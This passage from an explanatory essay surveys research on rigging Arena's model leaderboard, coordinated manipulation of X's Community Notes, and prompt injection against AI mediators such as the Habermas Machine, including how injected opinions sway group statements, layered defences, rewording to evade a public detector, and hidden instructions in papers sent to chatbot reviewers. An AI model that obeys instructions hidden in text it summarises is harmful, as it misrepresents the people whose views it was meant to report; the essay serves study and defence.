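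A real attacker would have to work out which models were answering. Min and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise models from their replies and tested it on three models on the real site, where it identified at least 22 of every 30 replies correctly. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, an attacker using this classifier gained about five places with the better of the two strategies.

Other estimates of how many votes an attacker needs differ because they count different contests. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) puts the number at roughly a thousand, counting only contests in which the attacker believes the target is taking part. Min and colleagues count every contest the attacker has to go through, and say the same approach then needs more than 10,000 to gain a single place.

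They also tried three defences. One suspended users who cast the same vote many times in a row. This removed 80% of the gain from an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent, but an attacker can avoid suspension by varying those votes. Another used a statistical test to find users who vote unlike the public. It caught one version of the attack, but when the attacker made about a fifth of the votes look normal, detection fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.

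The third defence discards votes that contradict the existing scores. Its strictest form discards any win for the underdog when the favourite had more than a 70% chance of winning. Even then, the attacks gained six or seven places. The filter would also discard honest votes. If one model truly beats another 75% of the time, a quarter of the honest votes are upsets, and deleting them all would make the favourite appear to win every time. If the old scores were wrong, the filter would also delete much of the evidence of the error.

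An attacker can even rig a leaderboard with sincere votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) took about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and let an attacker add up to 10,000 more. The attacker could raise a target model by up to 15 places by writing every prompt in a language that suited it and always voting for the better answer. Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd to 18th. A strategyproof rule would not prevent this, because the attacker does not misreport any preferences.

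Giving each language equal weight would stop an attacker from flooding the site with Hungarian. But it would make each vote in a rarely used language count for more, so a few false votes there could do a lot of damage.

Developers can also enter extra models. In the same study, adding ten copies of a model that usually lost to the target but beat the target's rivals raised the target by as many as 15 places, though one to seven was more typical. Fleisig and colleagues attribute this to the Borda count that underlies Bradley-Terry scores. When they tested a variant that gives less weight to wins by weak models, the largest gain fell from 15 places to 8, while the average gain rose slightly. The variant is based on a rule used in Nauru, which gives one point to a voter's first choice, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third, and so on. Studies of elections there found strategic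 voting much less effective than in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count. Nauru's rule does not prevent all manipulation, since the third councillor's lie would still win the vote for the pool.

### How many false votes a ranking can survive

The number of rigged votes an attacker needs depends heavily on how close the models' scores are. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, that was two votes out of 57,477, both from contests the leader had lost to models ranked below 40th. The two models that swapped places were versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores, so the change is less serious than it sounds, but readers still shouldn't make much of a narrow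 first place. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) looked beyond first place in seven datasets and found that changing under 1% of the comparisons could substantially alter the rankings.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, propose that when a leaderboard claims one model leads another, it also state how many false votes that claim can withstand. Suppose a model has won 600 of 1,000 contests against a rival. If 200 of those wins were forged, the genuine record would be 400 to 400. If an attacker had instead changed 100 losses into wins, the true record would be 500 to 500. The lead can therefore survive somewhat fewer than 200 forged votes or 100 altered ones, since the limit must also allow for chance.

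Using 1.8 million Arena votes, Khosravi and Huo could guarantee the order of clearly separated models against about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes. For the closest of the four pairs they followed over time, the guarantee held against about 200. Ordinary confidence intervals don't provide this protection. In simulations where the promoted model was actually slightly worse, 100 forged votes made the intervals certify the wrong order 40% of the time, and 400 did so every time.

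Leaderboards with more votes are harder to rig. Fleisig and colleagues found that gaining two or three places took under 2,000 rigged votes in their dataset of 100,000, and that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the total. On Arena's main text leaderboard, which has over 5 million votes, the same gain might take up to 100,000 rigged votes.

### What Arena has changed

When the first of these studies appeared, the site already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and its developers were adding reCAPTCHA and logins. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the company later strengthened its limit on how often a very common prompt can count, a change made in July 2025 that removes about 10% of votes. It also improved a filter for conversations in which a user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which affects less than 4% of votes.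 This filter would not stop a classifier like Min and colleagues', which can identify a model from ordinary replies.

In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Of all the changes, this one targets rigging most directly, but the company doesn't say how many votes it removes, and an attacker who mixes in normal votes may evade it. In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently, with little effect on the rankings. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote a prompt can vote on the resulting videos. A separate leaderboard for AI agents, launched in June 2026, also draws on behaviour such as whether users download the files an agent produces.

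Under the policy that Arena (2026) published in April, developers may still test several unreleased versions of a model anonymously. Khosravi and Huo mention a developer that tested 27. If 27 equally good versions received scores with independent random errors, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high, even with no false votes. Arena marks such scores as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes, which should remove much of this advantage.

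Nobody has shown publicly that the attacks would work on the site as it is now. Min and colleagues used old votes to avoid contaminating the real ones, and Fleisig and colleagues, for ethical reasons, did not test on the live rankings.

### What honest people lose

A rule that limits the effect of lying usually also discards some of the information in honest reports. For example, if people's errors are independent and normally distributed, a large group that uses the median needs about 57% more members to be as accurate as a group that uses the mean.

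A trimmed mean is a compromise that drops the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. In the repair example this gives 13, even if the person who thinks 16 reports 100. But if the person who thinks 14 reports 100 instead, the rule averages 12, 13 and 16 and gives about 13.7, so the lie moves the result a little closer to 14. Two people who both lie and report 100 can raise the result above 40.

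The median also discards information about how strongly people feel. Suppose five labellers report weights of 1, 1, 1, −5 and −5 for some feature. Training on the median, 1, would favour the feature, whereas training on the mean, −1.4, would count against it. If all five are honest, the median gives three people something they mildly like and two people something they hate. But the software would receive the same five numbers if the last two labellers were exaggerating true weights of −1, and in that case the true mean is 0.2, which has the same sign as the median.

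Community Notes uses bridging-based ranking, which rewards support from people who usually disagree with each other rather than total support. This can reduce the influence of a one-sided group, but it also gives less weight to a correct view that only one side holds.

The fifth person in the repair example might have reported 100 weeks honestly, because only they had seen the cracked foundations. The median would then leave out the best-informed answer. The mean would include it but, at 29.8 weeks, would still be far too low. If the members can talk to each other, asking that person to explain the number would help more than either rule.

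## Coordinated ratings in Community Notes

Volunteer contributors to Community Notes write the corrections, called notes, and rate each other's notes Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. Under bridging-based ranking, X shows a note to the public only if it has support from opposing sides, and few notes get that support. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) counts 1.85 million notes up to January 2025, of which about 8% had the status required for display.

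Other platforms have since adopted similar systems. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), Meta initially based its own version on X's published algorithm, so a weakness in that algorithm can affect other platforms too.

### How X scores a note

At the core of the system is a formula that predicts the rating each person will give each note:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

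- $\hat r_{un}$ is the predicted rating of note $n$ by rater $u$, where 1 means Helpful, 0.5 Somewhat Helpful and 0 Not Helpful.
- $\mu$ is a constant that reflects how favourably people rate notes in general.
- $i_u$ is the rater's leniency.
- $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness, meaning the support that leniency and viewpoint don't explain.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, on a single scale that usually corresponds to left and right in politics. Their product is positive if rater and note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

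The software calculates the values that best reproduce all the ratings people have given, without any data on their politics. A rater's viewpoint is therefore only a summary of their past ratings. X's basic requirement for showing a note is a helpfulness above 0.40.

Suppose that $\mu$ and every rater's leniency are both 0.17, so that an average note would get 0.34 from a neutral rater. Two notes each have 90% support:

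| | Raters with viewpoint +0.5 | Raters with viewpoint −0.5 | Helpful ratings | Helpfulness $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 say Helpful | 0 of 10 say Helpful | 90 | 0.16 |
| Note B | 18 of 20 say Helpful | 18 of 20 say Helpful | 36 | 0.56 |

Note A's supporters rate it 0.66 above the 0.34 baseline, and its opponents rate it 0.34 below. A neutral rater would rate it halfway between, 0.16 above the baseline, so its helpfulness is 0.16. Its viewpoint of 1 adds 0.5 to supporters' ratings ($0.34+0.16+0.5=1$) and subtracts 0.5 from opponents' ratings ($0.34+0.16-0.5=0$). Both sides give Note B an average of 0.9, so its helpfulness is 0.56. X would therefore show Note B and not Note A. Note A would have scored no higher with 900 supporters on the same side than it did with 90.

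The real calculation also penalises large values, which changes both scores but leaves them on the same sides of the threshold. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) explains that the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint. The software therefore attributes support to shared politics where it can. The penalty also holds down the scores of notes with few ratings.

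### Errors and sabotage in simulated ratings

Nobody knows the true helpfulness of a real note, so it is hard to count the system's mistakes. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore used simulated notes and raters. They assigned each of 20,000 notes a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and each of 10,750 raters a true leniency and viewpoint, then generated about 1.84 million ratings distributed like those in X's data. They ran X's published code on these ratings and compared its decisions with the ones it would have made using the true values.

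The study defines four error rates. The suppression rate is the share of helpful notes that the software fails to publish, and the pollution rate is the share of published notes that are unhelpful. The infiltration rate is the share of unhelpful notes that the software publishes, and the waste rate is the share of unpublished notes that are helpful.

With only honest raters, infiltration and waste rarely exceeded 20%, but suppression was high. The paper gives inconsistent figures for it, 30–40% for the baseline in one passage and over 40% under all conditions in another. Suppression passed 80% when raters differed widely in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the published ones were unhelpful. In the baseline, though, published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that deserved publication, so most of the wrongly published notes must have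 been almost helpful enough to deserve it.

Suppression was 1.3% in a smaller test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes. Notes in the main simulation averaged about 92 ratings, so missing ratings probably cause much of the suppression in the main simulation, although the smaller test also used less varied notes.

Truong and colleagues then added saboteurs, who mark down notes because they are helpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, the software published only unhelpful notes. Saboteurs who attacked only one side's notes had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all of that side's notes, and the other side's notes were unaffected. Suppressing 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarised the raters were and whose notes they chose to rate.

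The collapse is abrupt because X's code drops raters whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two thirds of the time. Once there are enough saboteurs to change the verdicts, their ratings match often enough to pass this test.

These percentages are hard to convert into a number of real attackers. X's data for June 2025 covers about 1.15 million raters, and 5% of them would be nearly 58,000 accounts. But simulated saboteurs rate randomly assigned notes, whereas real ones can all rate the same note, where a few dozen people may be a large share of the raters. The simulation also assumes that saboteurs can tell which notes are helpful, and that people rate according to X's formula plus some random noise. The second assumption favours the algorithm, since real ratings don't fit the formula that neatly. Simulated ratings also can't show how many people on X behave like saboteurs.

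### Fabricating agreement between opponents

Getting a bad note shown seems harder than hiding a good one, because the attacker needs support from both sides. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X, showed how an attacker could fake that support. The software infers an account's viewpoint solely from its past ratings, so someone who controls several accounts can have some rate old notes as a left-leaning person would and others as a right-leaning person would. When all the accounts later rate one note Helpful, the software treats this as agreement between people with opposing viewpoints. This fake-identity attack requires each account to have a rating history. In a simulation, 100 accounts that had each rated 100 notes ended up with viewpoints ranging from −0.4 to 0.4.

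Selvam and colleagues next calculated how many extra ratings would lift real notes over the threshold. If attackers could hold any viewpoint from −1 to 1, up to 10.7% of the notes scoring below the median of 0.24 needed fewer than ten. The figure falls to 7.0% if attackers are limited to the range of viewpoints that the simulated accounts reached.

The attack works best on notes with middling scores. Of all notes below the display threshold, 27% to 32% needed fewer than ten coordinated ratings to cross it. At most 1% of notes in the bottom quarter could cross with that few, and none of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could. The same method can also push a displayed note back below the threshold.

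The calculations showed that a Not Helpful rating can sometimes raise a note's score under this formula. On a graph of each rating against the rater's viewpoint, the score is the height of the best-fitting straight line at viewpoint zero. Suppose everyone who has rated the note is near −0.5 and called it Helpful. If someone at −1 now calls it Not Helpful, the line tilts, dropping at that end and rising at zero. This amounts to assuming that people like the note more the further they are from −1, although nobody in the centre or on the other side has rated it. X's requirement of at least four Helpful ratings from each side should stop a note from being shown on this basis alone.

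To estimate what an attack on one note would cost, the paper uses a simple model:

$$C=c_m+n_v n_a c_a+n_v c_v$$

Here $c_m$ is the cost of training a model to predict how the software will score notes, $n_v$ is the number of ratings needed, $n_a$ is the number of accounts needed per rating, $c_a$ is the cost of maintaining an account and $c_v$ is the cost of casting a rating. Training costs almost nothing because X publishes its code and its ratings. Each account needs a verified phone number, which costs about $3 a month. Casting a rating takes ten seconds of work, which costs about 5 cents at California's minimum wage. Ten ratings from ten accounts therefore cost about $30.50.

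That estimate is low for a first attack. It covers only one month of phone service, but accounts must be at least six months old before they can rate notes. It also leaves out the ratings that establish each account's viewpoint. At 5 cents each, 100 ratings per account would add $50 unless the attacker automated them. Later attacks would be cheaper if the attacker could reuse the accounts.

Some of X's safeguards make it risky to reuse the same accounts. X looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar ratings, and it rechecks scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. The rule requiring four Helpful ratings from each side is less useful, since accounts with fabricated viewpoints can easily satisfy it.

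X has also deployed a defence called population sample filtering, which increases $n_a$. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes through notifications and a feed of notes that need attention. It now recalculates each note's score from only these requested ratings and withholds the note if this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings. Attackers can't choose which accounts X asks. If X asked 1% of accounts, an attacker would need about 100 times as many, which would raise the cost to roughly $3,000.

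Selvam and colleagues justify the filter with this cost argument and don't report testing it against the attack. As they describe it, the filter only blocks notes from being shown, so it would not get a good note shown if attackers had voted it down.

### Giving some raters more weight

After X's formula has accounted for viewpoint, it gives every rater an equal say in a note's helpfulness. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose to change this with one extra number per rater, $\rho_u$:

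$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+\rho_u i_n+f_u f_n$$

This number measures how strongly a person's ratings respond to the helpfulness of notes, after accounting for the person's leniency and viewpoint. Everyone starts at 1. People who rate at random or purely along party lines move toward zero, and their ratings count for less. Goyal and colleagues fitted the model to 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. The median rater stayed at about 1, while the lowest 1% fell to 0.48 or below. On notes with many ratings, the model reached the same accuracy as X's formula with 26–40% fewer ratings. Accuracy here means agreement with each model's own later scores, so a model that settled quickly on a wrong answer would also appear accurate.

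They tested the model against scattered bad raters by altering the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 people. For a third of these people, the altered ratings followed their party. For another third they were random, and for the rest they were always Helpful. The altered raters' average weight fell to between 0.48 and 0.62, while honest raters' average stayed at 1 or slightly above. In a random pair of one altered and one honest rater, the altered one had the lower weight about 96% of the time.

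The model did less well against coordinated suppression. In this test, 100 groups of 10 to 80 raters from one side gave the lowest possible rating to well-regarded notes from the other side. Measured by squared change, the targeted notes' scores moved 8.2% to 38.8% less than under X's formula, which means the typical change was only about 4% to 22% smaller. The attackers were real raters with established records, which probably explains why the model did not discount them more.

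Neither test covers fabricated viewpoints. Accounts built for that attack would probably keep nearly full weight, because they acquire their viewpoints by rating old notes much as the model predicts, including on helpfulness. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could rate honestly to gain influence and then use it on a few targets, and they do not claim that the model is strategyproof.

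### Organised raters and disappearing notes on X

The best-documented case of organised rating comes from the 2024 UK election. The news site Indicator identified five accounts that worked together to remove notes from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts linked to the Conservative Party. The five accounts voted down 97% of the corrective notes on these posts. They also proposed notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words.

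An unusually high proportion of the notes the group targeted lost their Helpful status. Indicator describes this as possibly the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes, but could not establish who was behind it. The group's objections were not always wrong, and other people may have shared them, so some of the notes might have lost that status anyway.

Organisers can also recruit raters openly. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note Not Helpful after the note had refuted one of the channel's claims. The note lost its Helpful status about a day later. Researchers found at least twenty other such appeals from that channel and another.

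Notes often disappear without any known campaign. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 30.2% of them later disappeared. Ratings came in 39% faster once a note was displayed. People who usually agreed with its author then rated it more favourably, and people who usually disagreed rated it less favourably. When the researchers reran the algorithm without these opponents' ratings, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

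Chuai and colleagues conclude that polarised rating contributes to the disappearances, and that note quality probably matters less. But removing a group that tends to vote notes down would almost certainly raise scores, so the rerun doesn't establish that the notes deserved to stay. The data also can't distinguish an organised group from people who independently dislike the same note. Some disappearances may be corrections, because notes receive more ratings after they are displayed, and these can bring down a bad note that was approved on only a few votes.

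A small number of raters have a large influence even if they never coordinate. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) found that about 20% of raters account for about 80% of all ratings, and that the most active tenth are also the most polarised. When the study recalculated every note's status without the ten most active of roughly 1.3 million raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) no longer qualified for display.

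Those ten people didn't necessarily cause X to show 4,587 bad notes, because removing anyone's ratings leaves less evidence, and that alone can push a note from just above the threshold to below it. Nudo and colleagues also recalculated notes older than two weeks, whose status X normally freezes. Removing the same number of ratings at random would help show how much the result depends on who the raters are. X's check without the most active 0.1%, about 1,300 people on these figures, guards against notes that are shown only because of this group, but not against the group keeping notes hidden.

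### AI-written notes

In September 2025, X began letting AI systems propose notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a year later X was displaying 86% more notes per day, although AI may not account for the whole increase. X's own Grok-based AI writer produced 41% of all notes proposed in June 2026 and 52% of the notes that were rated Helpful and shown. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note proposed by a human.

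Anyone may run an AI writer, but its 50 most recent notes must first pass automatic checks for working links, abusive language and opinionated wording. After that, its quota depends on its record. It may submit 50 notes a day if the share of its notes rated Helpful exceeds the share rated Not Helpful by 10 percentage points, and 500 a day if the margin is 20 points. People's ratings still determine which notes X shows, so every attack described above also works on AI-written notes.

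Some independent evidence suggests that these notes are good at winning agreement. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 0.1 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

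X nevertheless displayed 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings, versus 51 for the human ones. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

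Since February 2026, contributors have also been able to suggest changes to an AI's draft. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these collaborative notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. The AI often adopted factual corrections and additional context but rarely adopted opinions about policy. Suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim improved its score the most, though this finding comes from only 285 revisions. X still displayed collaborative notes less often than notes by humans or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them.

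Even without an attacker, AI writers can bias the system by affecting which posts get notes. X's AI writer skips a post if it predicts that no note will win agreement. On its largest feed of candidate posts, this filter dropped about a quarter of the posts for which people had written a successful note. The filter might also skip false claims on divisive subjects, where agreement is rare but a correction could be valuable. However, Miller and colleagues report that human notes often do well on fast-moving or nuanced topics, so human writers could fill some of the gaps.

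Notes by X's writer also receive fewer ratings, about 40% as many per note as other writers' notes. They made up 41% of proposed notes but received 22% of all ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but Selvam and colleagues found that notes with fewer ratings tend to be easier to manipulate.

Part of the saving comes from a program that checks new ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three or four ratings. A few people who rate quickly might therefore get a good note deleted before most contributors have seen it. The program takes the raters' viewpoints into account, which should make this harder for one side to do alone.

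## Instructions hidden in the text an AI reads

Community Notes receives ratings as numbers, so an attacker has to influence the result through the scoring formula. When a language model combines written opinions into one statement, an attacker can influence it more directly by hiding instructions in an opinion, a technique called prompt injection. Researchers have tested this with data from the Habermas Machine, an experimental AI mediator built at Google DeepMind.

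### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of the machine with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question.

| Step | What happens | Participants' text that a model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Each member privately writes 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 | None yet |
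| Candidate statements | A language model drafts 16 group statements | Everyone's opinions, side by side |
| Predicted rankings | A smaller model predicts how each member would rank the drafts | One member's opinion at a time |
| Simulated election | A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner | None |
| First vote | Members rank the winners of several such elections | None |
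| Critiques | Each member privately criticises the top statement | None yet |
| Revision | The system drafts and selects new statements, and members rank them | All opinions and critiques |
| Final choice | Members choose between the best first statement and the best revised one | None |

The drafting model is the most exposed because it reads the attacker's text together with everyone else's. The ranking model uses each member's opinion only to predict that member's ranking, so an injection should affect only one of the five votes at that stage. But the election can only choose among the drafts it receives, so if all 16 follow the attacker's instructions, the other four votes can't correct the result.

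Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with people by giving 75 groups one statement by the machine and one by a participant who acted as mediator. These mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The groups in this comparison did not write critiques. In groups that did, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time.

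The views of group members also moved closer together. In one set, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions showed no such change.

These results are outdated as evidence of how well AI can write for a group, because the researchers collected their data in 2023 using versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. But they also published the opinions, which others could use to test attacks. Their own experiments did not cover attacks, and they list good faith among participants as a condition for using the method.

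### One injected opinion in a small group

Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025) dropped that condition in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*. In the January 2026 version, they took 62 yes-or-no policy questions from the published data, each with three to six opinions, and replaced one opinion on each question with an injection. Three small models, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano and the Swiss Apertus 8B, then wrote group statements with and without the injection.

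A classifier labelled every statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing or ambiguous. The researchers kept only the cases in which the statement written without an attack matched the majority of the opinions, which left 35,521 pairs of statements. An invented example with 100 pairs shows how they measured success:

| | Agrees under attack | Ambiguous under attack | Disagrees under attack |
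|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees without attack | 38 | 1 | 1 |
| Ambiguous without attack | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Disagrees without attack | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The attack success rate is the share of pairs whose label changed (those off the diagonal), which here is 35%. If the attacker wanted agreement, three of the pairs counted as successes moved the wrong way. Leaving out every pair with an ambiguous statement would reduce the rate to 16 out of 74, or 22%.

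With LLaMA, the real rate was about 26% to 39% for most groups of topics, which ranged from taxation to health. Direct orders to the model and texts claiming that agreement was impossible succeeded 35% to 52% of the time across the three models, compared with 25% to 32% for emotional language and invented statistics.

Gudiño and colleagues also checked which political parties would benefit, by comparing the questions with the 2024 manifestos of 15 parties that had no part in the original discussions. With LLaMA, success rates ranged from 41% to nearly 80% for the Conservatives, Reform UK and the Northern Irish unionist parties, and were generally below 27% for the rest. With Apertus the gap was smaller, with rates of 30% to 50% for the conservative and unionist parties and under 25% for the others. With GPT-4.1 Nano, the rate exceeded 40% for Reform UK and two of the unionist parties.

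This may be because the groups had rejected these parties' positions more often, which would leave more statements for an attack to change in the parties' favour. The models could also have a political leaning. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A single injection can still work in a larger group. The researchers repeated the test with comments by Swiss parliamentary candidates, combining 5 to 40 at a time, and one injection changed some statements even when there were more than 30 contributors.

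### Changes that obedience does not explain

A changed statement doesn't prove that the model followed the attacker's instructions, because the injection also removed the real opinion it replaced. If three members support a policy and two oppose it, replacing one supporter leaves a tie. A model that ignored the injection should then describe the group as divided, but the study would count that as a successful attack.

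The models were also unreliable without any attack. Their statements failed to match the majority 57% to 62% of the time, compared with 32% for the Habermas Machine. The study kept only the cases that a model had got right, so it probably included some that the model got right by chance, and almost any change to the input could make the model get those wrong.

Later results support this suspicion. Gudiño-Rosero, the lead author, extended the study to seven models in a doctoral thesis and recalculated the majority without the attacker's opinion when testing defences. With no defence, 57.9% of LLaMA's statements changed under attack. A detector that deleted over 99% of the injections lowered this only to 47.7%, so obedience to them can't explain most of the remaining changes.

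The differences between types of rhetoric are better evidence that injections work, because every type replaced an opinion but some changed far more statements than others. A cleaner test would replace the same opinion with a harmless sentence and subtract the resulting changes.

In the thesis, attacks in favour of a policy turned 79% of ambiguous statements and 58% of disagreeing statements into agreeing ones. Ambiguous statements were less stable than clear ones in all seven models. An attacker would therefore have the best chance where the group is most evenly divided, which is also where an outsider would find it hardest to notice a changed statement.

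### A defence in three layers

The first layer is the detector, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, an open model that classifies texts by a written policy. Gudiño and colleagues had it read each contribution separately. It flagged 99.31% of 10,926 injected texts and none of 753 sincere opinions. The software replaced each flagged text with a note that the opinion had been deleted.

The detector raised no false alarms on 753 opinions, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, using it on the 27,921 valid responses to the UK vaping consultation would mean deleting the views of about 110 people. The detector's policy also bans any mention of AI, but one question in the dataset is about whether to restrict the use of algorithms in hiring, and a sincere answer could easily break that rule.

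The second layer changes the drafting model's input. A classifier reduces each remaining opinion to agree, disagree or ambiguous, and another language model lists the person's reasons as bullet points. The drafting model never receives the original wording, so it should not receive the commands either. However, the bullet points can lose nuance or include reasons that nobody gave, and the model that writes them could follow an injected command.

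For the third layer, the researchers trained LLaMA further on 239 other questions. They rewarded it for matching the majority and for staying close in meaning to the statement it would have written without an attack. The trained model lists and counts every member's position before it writes a statement.

With ambiguous statements excluded, the first two layers reduced the success rate to between 1.8% and 11.8%, and the training reduced it to between 0% and 1.9%. Differences within the 0% to 1.9% range mean little, because the classifier mislabelled about 2% of individual opinions when it was tested.

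The defence looks much weaker when ambiguous statements are included. In Gudiño-Rosero's results, adding the bullet points to the detector lowered LLaMA's rate only from 47.7% to 41.6%, and the training lowered it to 20.2%. Gudiño and colleagues had left these statements out of their measure because small disturbances can easily tip an uncertain case. But an attacker who wants to block an agreement may only need to make a clear majority look divided, which the narrower measure would miss.

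The protection also has the drawback of changing some of the model's positions when nobody is attacking. In the thesis, the defended and undefended models took different positions in about 15% of cases without an injection. The earlier figure, which left out ambiguous statements, was 1.2% to 3.7%.

Much of the improvement seems to come from better counting. When Gudiño-Rosero gave the model a calculator to tally positions instead of the extra training, the rate was 29.6%, about halfway between the results with and without the training. Two defences from security research, which train a model to resist injections or add protective tokens to its input, were less effective, with rates of 46% to 47%.

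If counting is the problem, a convener could ask participants to tick a box for their position and have ordinary software count the answers. An injection could then no longer change the reported majority, but it could still distort the reasons and conditions in the statement. The experiments do not measure this distortion, because a statement supporting a higher minimum wage counts as agreement whether or not it exempts small firms.

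### Larger models, persistent attackers and the full system

All seven models tested are small and much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. A stronger model might be better at recognising that a participant's text is not an instruction, but it might also be better at carrying out instructions. These results can't show which effect is larger.

The attacks were limited as well. The researchers wrote 40 texts, eight for each type of rhetoric, and inserted the relevant policy. A real attacker could download the detector and keep rewording an injection until it passed. If each version had an independent 0.69% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give the attacker even odds:

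$$1-0.9931^{100}\approx 0.50$$

An instruction that evades the detector would still have to influence the model that writes the statement. But an attacker can try different versions in private, with almost no effort, and submit only the best one. Gudiño-Rosero considers this a basic limit of detection, because publishing a detector also lets attackers study it. A convener could keep the detector secret, but then participants could not check why it had deleted an opinion.

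The tests also cover only part of the Habermas Machine. In the tests, a model read the opinions once and wrote one statement, whereas the full system drafts 16, holds a simulated election and lets the members vote. If one draft follows an injection, the others may well follow it too, because the same model writes them all from the same text. If the drafts were independent and each had a 50% chance of following the injection, all 16 would do so only once in 65,536 attempts. An attacker would gain nothing by making the model produce many copies of one bad draft, because the machine's voting rule prevents the number of near-identical candidates from affecting the outcome.

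The members' votes are probably the best protection against a crude attack. Four people who want to keep the voting age at 18 will notice a statement that lowers it. They are less likely to notice a new condition in the final sentence, especially if they agree with the rest. The attacker can also use the critiques to give the model instructions a second time.

This protection weakens as groups grow, since nobody can compare a statement with a thousand opinions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* proposes splitting 1,000 people into 100 virtual tables of ten, then combining the tables' statements in two further rounds. Gudiño and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement to contain attacks. An injection would first have to take over one table's statement, which would then have to compete with those from the other 99. But that statement might repeat the instruction, and the model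 in the next round would then read it too.

### Exaggeration without instructions

A participant can also mislead the model without giving it instructions. Suppose someone would accept a small rise in the minimum wage but writes that any rise would ruin every small business in town. No filter can safely remove this, because another participant might write the same sentence and mean it. The detector's policy allows false claims, as long as the text doesn't try to override the model's task.

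The Habermas Machine offers some protection against exaggerated feelings because it turns predicted approval into rankings, so a furious objection counts no more than a mild one in the simulated election. But exaggeration can still change the predicted ranking. The machine would predict that this person would rank a statement supporting a small rise near the bottom, when they might actually have ranked it second. The exaggeration may also make the drafting model less likely to recommend any rise.

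Exaggerating in critiques may work even better, since Tessler and colleagues found that revised statements gave dissenters weight out of proportion to their numbers. Participants in that study had little reason to exploit this, because no real policy depended on the outcome.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* acknowledges that the machine treats opinions as sincere, and warns that people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use. It calls for red teaming, in which researchers play the attacker. Neither Tessler and colleagues nor Gudiño and colleagues tested exaggeration. Researchers could do so by privately recording each participant's true position, then paying some participants according to how close the final statement came to that position and the rest a flat fee. If the final statements were closer to the true positions of the first group than to those of the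 flat-fee group, and the first group's written opinions were more extreme than their true positions, exaggeration would have worked.

### Hidden instructions in papers under review

In peer review, researchers judge each other's papers before publication, and an attacker can influence that judgment without being one of the reviewers. Some reviewers give the paper to a chatbot and paste its answer into the review form, so the paper's author can hide instructions to the chatbot in the paper, in white or tiny type that a human reader won't see. Several authors have been caught doing this.

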